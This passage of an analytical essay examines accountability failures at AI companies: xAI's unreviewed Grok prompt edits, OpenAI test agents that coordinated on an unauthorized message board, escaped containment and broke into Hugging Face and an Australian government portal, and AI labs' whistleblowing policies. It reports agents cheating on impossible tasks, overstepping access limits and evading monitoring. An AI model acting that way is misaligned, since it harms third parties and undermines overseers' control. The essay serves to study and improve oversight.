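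The second change came at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* described how Grok talked about attacks on white farmers when someone asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

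xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies and had skipped the normal code review, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. It didn't disclose what happened to the people involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

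On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to the code around the model rather than an employee. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist views in users' posts. It also blamed some of Grok's instructions, including one telling it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

Grok 4, which xAI released the next day, had related problems. When a user asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The software developer Simon Willison quoted xAI's explanation of both faults. xAI tried to fix them by changing the prompt again.

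### How much was the employee's fault?

xAI's account of February makes the just-culture test for culpability surprisingly hard to apply. If the employee asked nobody, it is odd that reviewers had a chance to miss the change. Perhaps the employee submitted it for the usual code review but didn't ask anyone whether the idea was sensible. In that case, the reviewers failed at least as badly as the employee did.

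On those facts, the February change looks more like a mistake than a violation. The employee had seen negative posts about the company's owner and thought the change would help. A colleague might well have thought the same. Babuschkin told users that "people make mistakes", which fits a just culture, but his remark about OpenAI doesn't. A new employee's unfamiliarity with the company is a reason to train them and review their work more carefully, but it can't explain why the reviewers let the change through.

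The May change was more serious because it skipped the review. If the employee knowingly skipped it when they could have waited for approval, they were culpable and xAI had good reason to discipline them. But how culpable they were would depend on whether engineers regularly skipped the review for urgent fixes, or whether a manager had asked for this change. xAI knew to within minutes when the change happened, so it probably also had a record of who made it. It could have withheld the employee's name and still explained how they got around the review.

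Even if the employee acted deliberately, xAI was responsible for making it possible. The February change had done limited damage and shown that a political instruction could reach users without an effective check. Three months later, someone could still change Grok's instructions on X without any review. The executive in charge of releasing changes to Grok should have had to explain what the company had done during those three months.

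The employee and the executive can both be fully to blame, since they did different things wrong. Their failures also need different remedies. Suppose 30 employees can edit a live prompt, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making a harmful edit in a year. The chance of at least one harmful edit that year is about 26 per cent. If the company dismisses the person who made the last one and hires a similar replacement, the chance is still 26 per cent. If a second person has to approve every edit and misses one harmful edit in ten, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

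Another reason not to settle for blaming a single employee is that the February change protected Musk from criticism and the May change promoted a claim close to his own. He had accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. There is no public evidence that he ordered either change. But he controls xAI, so its "thorough investigation" was never going to convince people who suspected him. An outside investigator with access to the edit history and the relevant messages could have checked whether he was involved.

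xAI's explanation in July was more useful to engineers because it identified a fault they could repair. But it also left out who had approved the update and why it stayed live for 16 hours. A company can fail to hold anyone accountable by blaming the code, just as it can by blaming a junior employee.

### What happened to the promised remedies

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

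xAI kept the first promise, at least for a while, by putting the prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that the company regularly published the full text for several versions of Grok. Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing comparable for their most advanced systems.

However, the published prompts were not always the ones Grok was using. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness never appeared in their public history. xAI was updating the files by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month, but the prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025. xAI may have left Grok's instructions alone for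 ten months, but it edited them often in 2025, so the published version is more likely out of date.

Publishing prompts does have value. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argued that full disclosure would keep companies from quietly steering users towards opinions they favour. Its example was a hypothetical future Grok 4.0 that subtly guided people towards Musk's views. The real Grok 4 did look up his views, but xAI attributed this to the model's knowledge of who had built it, not to an instruction. If so, reading the prompt would not have revealed the problem.

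There is much less evidence about the new review. xAI has not explained how many people must approve a change or whether an executive can overrule them. Its safety frameworks list system prompts among its safeguards, but the passages on system prompts don't specify who may edit them. Any review in place by July 2025 did not stop the update that led to the antisemitic posts.

The monitoring team is just as hard to assess. If it was working in July, 16 hours was a very slow response to a public account praising Hitler. Later that month, xAI said it was "actively monitoring" Grok 4, but it didn't say how many people were doing so or whether they could switch the chatbot off.

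A year later, in July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload entire folders from their computers. One user reported that it had uploaded a password database, documents and photos. According to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, xAI disabled the feature and Musk promised to delete the data, but Willison had seen no official explanation for the uploads. The fault did not involve system prompts, so the 2025 remedies might not have prevented it, but it suggests that xAI still relied on users to find problems that its own checks should have caught.

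### Criticism from competitors

Researchers at other labs publicly criticized xAI in July 2025, after it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. He said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems with their release practices, but at least tested their models and documented the results.

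Both men worked for competitors that stood to gain if customers distrusted xAI, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. Barak said he had hesitated to comment because of this conflict of interest. Their main factual complaint was easy to check, though. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 and its earlier models without publicly disclosing safety tests. The company had committed to being transparent about its risk assessments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It didn't respond when Fortune asked whether a safety report existed.

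xAI's side of the story came mostly from Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, who said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, Marks was wrong to suggest that xAI did no testing, but right that it had not published the results. On Grok's offensive answers, xAI's position was that it had found the causes, changed the prompts and shared the changes.

That August, the company answered part of the criticism by publishing a new risk management framework and its first model card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety. But AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* attacked the framework's test for whether people might lose control of a model. A model passed if it lied less than half the time on questions that pressured it to lie. AI Lab Watch also argued that the questions had almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe.

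The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules but doesn't compete with xAI. In July 2025 its expert panel gave xAI a D and ranked it fourth of seven companies. A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F, ranked it seventh of nine, and reported no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and xAI was not among the five that answered the 2026 survey. It may therefore have more safety staff than outsiders can see, though it has had plenty of opportunity to describe them.

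### Risk owners without names

xAI had promised clearer accountability just before the first incident. In a draft framework dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) said it intended to appoint risk owners. The draft applied only to future models, so it didn't cover the version of Grok that users complained about days later. xAI planned to update it within three months, but took six.

The company has since revised the framework several times:

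| Version | Role of the risk owners | Employees who report that xAI isn't following the framework |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | Reduce risks; for example, one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | Can report anonymously, with protection from retaliation |
| August 2025 | Reduce risks; the three areas are gone | Same promise |
| December 2025 | Also carry out periodic audits and monitor for serious incidents | Same promise |
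| June 2026 | Reduce risks and monitor for incidents; no mention of audits | No such promise |

None of these versions identifies a risk owner by name or job title. An outsider can't tell whether the owner of cyber risk is a senior executive or a junior engineer, or whether xAI has filled the position. xAI also doesn't say who questions the risk owners or what happens if they do their job badly.

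The audits that xAI added in December 2025 were a weak check because the people responsible for managing the risks also had to audit whether staff followed the framework. Dropping the audits may not be a great loss. The new version of the framework relies on legal and compliance reviews, which could be more independent if the reviewers don't report to the people managing the risks.

Losing the promises to employees matters more. In June 2026, xAI also removed a statement that staff had whistleblower protections when they warned government agencies about imminent threats (xAI, 2026). Employees can still escalate incidents, and they may have protection under the law or other company policies. But an engineer who reports an unapproved edit to Grok no longer has a promise in the framework that xAI won't punish her.

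xAI has weakened its commitments on incidents too. In the draft it said it "would" immediately notify law enforcement about an imminent threat of serious harm, and afterwards review whether factors such as safety culture had contributed. From August, xAI said only that it "may" do these things. The June 2026 version no longer mentions safety culture. It is firmer elsewhere, since xAI now commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and to releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

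It isn't clear that any of the risk owners would have been responsible for the 2025 prompt changes. A political instruction to a chatbot isn't a weapon or a cyberattack, and the model was following its instructions. In June 2026 xAI added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, which fits those changes better. It would be simpler to make one senior manager responsible for Grok's live instructions, with the power to block any edit and a duty to explain to the board how a bad one got through.

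## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack: a dispute about culture

xAI could have put one manager in charge of Grok's instructions. It is harder to say who should have prevented OpenAI's worst accident of 2026, because several groups of staff each saw part of the danger. In July, AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using software tools, escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and blamed the company's culture. OpenAI answered that it slows down when it needs to.

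### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for such tests to see the most a model can do, and relies on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

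Staff had several chances to intervene, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alarm to agents in a hacking test, who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
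| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, removed the agents' access and had it rebuilt |
| 19 July | Another security alarm | They investigated, and began stopping the tests |

On 7 July, between the last two alarms, OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

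Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the following day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It found the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face and went public a day later. OpenAI had made the connection nine days after the break-in began, 23 days after the June alarm and about eight weeks after what the team saw in May.

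### What the leaders didn't know

In the technical report, OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 July. But on-call staff had identified a message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. The leaders therefore responded to what looked like compromised software, and the company restarted the same kind of test two days later. Chernobyl's operators likewise never got a useful warning about the control rods.

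On 26 August, OpenAI published two accounts of the attack, which differ on how serious a failure it was not to respond earlier. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post, says the same signals "should have" done so. The second wording is a much bigger concession, because it implies that staff fell short of a standard they could have met.

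It isn't obvious which standard the on-call staff missed on 27 June. After the attack, OpenAI said it would define which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who has the authority to pause or restart a test, which suggests the June rules were unclear on both points. Under a just culture, an investigator would ask whether a colleague with the same training would also have let the test continue, and quite possibly they would have. Hindsight also makes the decision look worse. OpenAI hasn't said how many other alarms the staff handled that month. If there were hundreds and nearly all were harmless, the one on 27 June would have stood out much less than it does in a table with four rows.

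The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then responders knew that agents in a test had taken control of an internal service. They had done well to block the known route and tell the software's maker about the flaw, but OpenAI concedes that nobody yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containing the agents. METR writes only that "OpenAI gave approval". Neither company says who gave it, what that person knew about the June alarm, or who had approved the original test.

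OpenAI identifies other causes too:

- It had not applied the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests.
- It used automated monitors to read the models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.
- Its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for probing the systems around them, which probably made both habits stronger.

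METR puts more weight on how OpenAI set up the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some had enough computing budget to run for days. OpenAI's figures support METR's view. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Somebody could have noticed that the models had never solved about a fifth of the tasks, and given the agents a way to stop, even though it is difficult to prove that a task is impossible and a test of maximum ability needs some very hard ones.

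METR's review doesn't establish whether OpenAI's culture was at fault, because it studied the agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and spoke at length with nine researchers. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could redact any non-public information. The review excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

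METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and whether a company's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. Investigators would also need to interview the on-call staff and whoever approved the restart.

### The delay in telling Australia

In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Nobody had instructed it to, according to Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI. „Firmy budujące AI są dalece niewystarczająco ostrożne”*. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, a delay it acknowledged at a hearing in October.

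Australia waited between ten days and almost six weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for whoever did it, so OpenAI had nothing to gain by waiting.

This was a different kind of failure from the missed warnings. In June and early July, staff could say that they didn't understand what they were seeing. By August, someone at OpenAI knew that one of its agents had entered a government system, and the company only had to decide whom to tell and when. A few days' delay could be reasonable, for example to check what the agent had seen. After that, the case for waiting weakens every day, because the system's owner can't fix the security hole or warn anyone affected until they know about it.

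OpenAI promised in its 26 August plan to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate". Australia heard 15 days later. Setting a deadline, such as 72 hours, and making one executive accountable for meeting it would leave much less to judgement.

### Robinson's argument

Robinson was in a good position to judge how OpenAI prepares its launches. He spent three and a half years there, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety policy, according to The Indian Express. His essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, appeared on 3 October. The argument goes roughly like this:

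1. OpenAI relies on trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response.
2. This approach guarantees that there will be failures from time to time.
3. The failures get bigger as the systems become more capable.
4. AI companies therefore need to get much closer to perfection the first time, as nuclear plants and busy airports do, with redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning.

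OpenAI would accept most of the first premise, since "iterative deployment" is its own term. Supporters of the practice usually argue that a company learns things from real users that it can't learn in a laboratory, and is better off learning them while its systems are still weak enough that mistakes do little harm.

But the Hugging Face attack came from a test, not a deployment. Most of the agents used a model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and none had the safeguards that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that years of releasing products had produced safeguards that work, and that OpenAI's mistake was to leave them out of its tests.

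Robinson has a good answer to this. He argues that the habit of trial and error had spread beyond products. In early July OpenAI found a serious problem in a test, patched the hole and resumed two days later. This approach was supposed to be safe because the test was sealed off. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* quotes him blaming such mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

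Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the claim that trial and error, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". This is true, but any approach short of perfection also fails eventually. If every launch has a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure in 12 launches is about 72 per cent. A far more careful company, with a 1 per cent chance per launch, would still face a chance of about 11 per cent. Trial and error differs from other approaches because the company needs some failures to find out what to fix.

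The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose better safeguards halve the number of serious failures with each generation of models, but each failure does three times as much damage as before. Total damage then grows by half every generation and more than triples after three, even though the safeguards keep improving, so trial and error is a terrible policy. If the damage per failure grew by only half each generation, the total would shrink, and trial and error would be reasonable.

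Nobody has figures good enough to distinguish between these views. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Altman called the Hugging Face attack the company's most severe incident so far, which fits Robinson's view. The article also says OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but a company that has just started looking harder will find more incidents even if they have not become more common.

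It's also unclear how much of this is specific to OpenAI. Anthropic discovered only after OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had also broken into real organizations during tests. If a company with a somewhat different culture made a similar mistake, the accident is weak evidence about OpenAI's culture. The way staff handled the earlier warnings is stronger evidence, because a company with good reporting habits could have had the same leak in May and closed it by June.

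### Reactors, airports and AI

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson's two proposals at length. He said that AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and that nobody should build significantly more capable systems until new science can ensure that they make safe choices when nobody is watching. He also said he had met no colleague at OpenAI from the nuclear industry or aviation. There may have been some he hadn't met, but the remark is striking because he had spent more than three years on the safety side of the company.

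But those industries also learned by trial and error. The nuclear industry only began to talk about safety culture after Chernobyl, and much of what makes flying safe comes from investigating crashes. If "the time for trial and error is over" means that AI companies must never have an accident, it sets a standard that no industry has met.

However, after a plane crash, people can still study the wreckage and change the other planes. Robinson thinks a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single nuclear meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. If he is right, and particularly if such an accident could be irreversible, the history of aviation is not very reassuring, because flying became safer by applying the lessons of crashes to later flights. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot"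 and wrote that its models were becoming capable enough that a real loss of control could occur. So the disagreement is mostly about how many more failures will be small enough to learn from, rather than whether to learn from them.

A second objection is that nuclear and aviation engineers understand their machines much better than AI researchers understand theirs. Engineers can calculate how a reactor heats up or how much load a wing will bear, and then add a safety margin. AI researchers can't yet predict what a model will do in a new situation, and a model, unlike a reactor, may look for a way out of the environment meant to contain it.

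This makes redundancy hard to achieve. Suppose a test has two barriers, and each fails once in 100 tests. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in the same test only once in 10,000 tests. But suppose both depend on the same piece of software, and in one test out of 200 an agent finds a flaw in it that defeats them both. The agent then gets out about once in 200 tests, and the second barrier adds little protection. Agents that search for weaknesses are good at finding flaws like this. OpenAI drew the same lesson and plans to use overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

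Robinson's second proposal suggests he sees the limits of the comparison. He points out that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and might behave differently afterwards. Nuclear engineers have no experience with that problem, and hiring them won't solve it.

High-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, have experience with the problem OpenAI had in June. They treat small anomalies as signs of bigger trouble, and an engineer with that training would probably have wanted to know why agents in a sealed test were talking to each other before letting them continue. That wouldn't require understanding how the model works. The comparison is much more useful for deciding when to stop than for deciding how to build a barrier.

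### How good is OpenAI's reply?

According to The Indian Express, an OpenAI spokesperson said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely during training. There is evidence for all of these claims.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused nearly all work in which its most capable models use software tools. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned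 to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The pauses don't refute Robinson, because they came after failures. A company that relies on trial and error would probably stop, fix the problem and start again. The September failure also came after a month of new safeguards, which supports his view that patching isn't enough.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence in OpenAI's favor. OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public had the model, and the company gave up a launch while its competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published what the tests found and what the model must do before release. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a firm standard or made a one-off decision under unusual public pressure.

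The new monitoring rules may matter most in the long run. OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For the most severe alarms, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

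A tired engineer can still get around this by deciding too quickly that an alarm is false, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some of their warnings that spring. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside the research teams review a sample of dismissed alarms each month.

The plan for outside assessors is the least developed part of the reply. In September Altman endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the most advanced AI development, and pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. How useful this is will depend on the terms. Anthropic gave METR's staff wide freedom to publish. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information. Under those terms, assessors could report a lot about OpenAI's agents without telling the public much about its managers.

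### Who answered for it

The August accounts don't identify any employee or executive as accountable for the attack, or mention anyone losing their job or pay over it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time Robinson left, but that was over their handling of sensitive information, in a case linked to contact with METR.

OpenAI has bodies that could have asked the questions and held someone to account. Its executives received regular updates during the response, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of safety leaders, reviewed the remedies. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. The public doesn't know whether any of them asked who had approved the restart, and there is no sign that anyone had to explain themselves to them.

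Outsiders have mostly directed their questions at OpenAI as a company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the break-in before it knew who was behind it, and that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These inquiries could reveal who made which decision, though a state suing a company has little reason to care which manager was responsible.

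Punishing the on-call staff would be a mistake on the known facts, and would teach their colleagues to keep quiet about the next odd alarm. The senior person who approved the restart and whoever decided that these tests didn't need monitors may have had good reasons, but they should at least have to explain them to the board. British regulators asked the same of TSB's chief information officer.

This should be easier next time, because OpenAI promised in its August plan to specify which teams must respond to an incident and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The company said then that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings. In September, under the White House accord, it committed to an internal checking team and an external auditor, both due by the end of the year. The auditor could start by requesting the name of whoever approved the 7 July restart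 and a record of what they had been told about 27 June.

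## OpenAI's exit agreements and the channels for raising concerns

Some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the leaders who needed to know did. Whether such employees speak up depends partly on what they have signed and whom they can safely tell. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts gave anyone leaving the company a strong financial reason never to criticize it.

### How the agreements worked

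OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or is earned, in stages over several years. Vox, which broke the story, reported that people who left had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity. The agreement lasted for life and forbade them to reveal that it existed. OpenAI gave some of them only a week to sign. OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell only when the company arranged a sale. Vox found that OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former employees from those sales.

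Departing OpenAI employees who refused to promise not to criticize the company could lose pay for work they had already done. Many companies instead offer departing staff extra money for this promise, so those who refuse keep everything they have already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024, and so risked losing nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He said this was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others signed, because the agreement stopped them from saying so.

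Within days of Vox's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then reported that his signature was on the corporate documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company. No executive is known to have lost pay or a job over the agreements.

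Even if OpenAI never used the clause, as may well be true, the threat to cancel $2 million could still silence everyone who read it.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. They said the contracts could have penalized workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and required workers to give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to a Washington Post report summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

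### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which TechRepublic also summarized:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of them over risks.
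2. Staff should have an anonymous way to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
3. Companies should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

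The letter mainly argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. For example, an engineer might believe her company is about to release a model that will help criminals break into hospitals. If no law forbids the release, she has no crime to report, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from telling anyone else.

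Sayidali and colleagues apply this argument to the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned a government body about the danger beforehand. One of the three, Karl Koch, leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for stronger protection. But the gap in legal protection they describe is real, and some legislators have started to close it.

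The fourth principle is the hardest to accept. The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should use it first. But suppose the engineer reports her concern, a committee considers it carefully and the company releases the model anyway. She and the company will disagree about whether the process worked. If she then publishes details of the weakness, she might help the criminals she is worried about. The third principle avoids most of this problem, because she could tell the public that she thinks the safeguards are inadequate without explaining how to get around them.

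### What OpenAI offers now

OpenAI says it opened an anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before the exit agreements became public. That October, it published a three-page policy on raising concerns. The current version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dates from January and is 13 pages long.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. An employee can report misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, to a manager, the human resources or legal departments, the compliance team, security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. In some types of cases, including retaliation, OpenAI may check on the employee 30 to 45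 days after the investigation ends.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches. If that doesn't work, they can go to the compliance team directly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. The aim is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation.

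A compliance officer who asked that question in June 2026 might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The review is much less useful to someone who thinks well-informed leaders are making a reckless decision, because Compliance can end the review after concluding that the right people have considered the decision.

The division between the two categories also means that an intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies leads to an investigation, as misconduct, while an unintentional failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework is treated as a safety concern and gets only the review. A company can learn as much from an accidental breach as from an intentional one, but to do so it also needs to collect the documents and interview people, even if it makes sense to discipline people only for intentional violations.

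OpenAI promises to share the name and information of someone who reports a concern only with people who need to know. It says it can't see the technical data that would identify someone using the Integrity Line anonymously, though it can send them questions through the line. In the European Union, OpenAI needs the person's explicit consent before it reveals their identity to anyone beyond authorized staff, unless the law requires it to, but it doesn't promise this to most of its staff elsewhere.

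Employees can take concerns to a government agency without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI treats leaking to the press, or giving confidential information to other outsiders without permission, as misconduct unless the law protects it, as it sometimes does in the EU. OpenAI has therefore adopted much of the letter's second principle but not the fourth. It doesn't offer staff an independent organization of technical experts to consult. Outside evaluators are obvious candidates for that role, but in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a case linked to contact with one of them, METR.

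AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the revised policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations it had sent the company on the previous version. But OpenAI doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is from its executives, and offers no appeal to someone who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI also warned that a promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, since most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

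### What other companies have published

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies' whistleblowing policies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It scored each policy on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously, and gave zero where it had no information.

| Company | What the public could read | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its scaling policy | 5.7 |
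| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A brief statement that staff have whistleblower protections | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | A code of ethics that mentions internal rules | 0.5 |
| Mistral AI | A statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | 0.5 |
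| DeepSeek | Nothing | 0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing | 0 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a dedicated whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic's covers only part of the subject. As AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) pointed out, Anthropic handles illegal conduct and other wrongdoing under policies it had not made public. Google and Meta scored well largely because they described their private policies to the institute. Meta was also developing a procedure for reporting AI risks to its chief AI officer, its director of alignment and risk, and others.

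In 2025 xAI said it kept its policy private because it applies only to xAI employees, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). This is a poor reason, because people deciding whether to work there would want to read the policy, and outside lawyers could point out gaps in a published version before an employee has to rely on it.

The scores are too rough to rank the top three. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which its policy clearly offers. It also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, though AIWI found none in the policy. These two apparent errors cancel out in the average.

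A company with a good policy can also have contracts that stop people from speaking out. Meta won an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from disparaging the company or promoting her memoir about it. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta's policy scored zero on exempting safety concerns from non-disparagement agreements, while the policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored between 7 and 9.

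All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so AI companies could too. Useful figures would include how many reports a company receives, how many are anonymous and how many lead to a change. If nearly all the reports are anonymous, staff probably don't trust the company's promise to protect them.

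### Do staff speak up?

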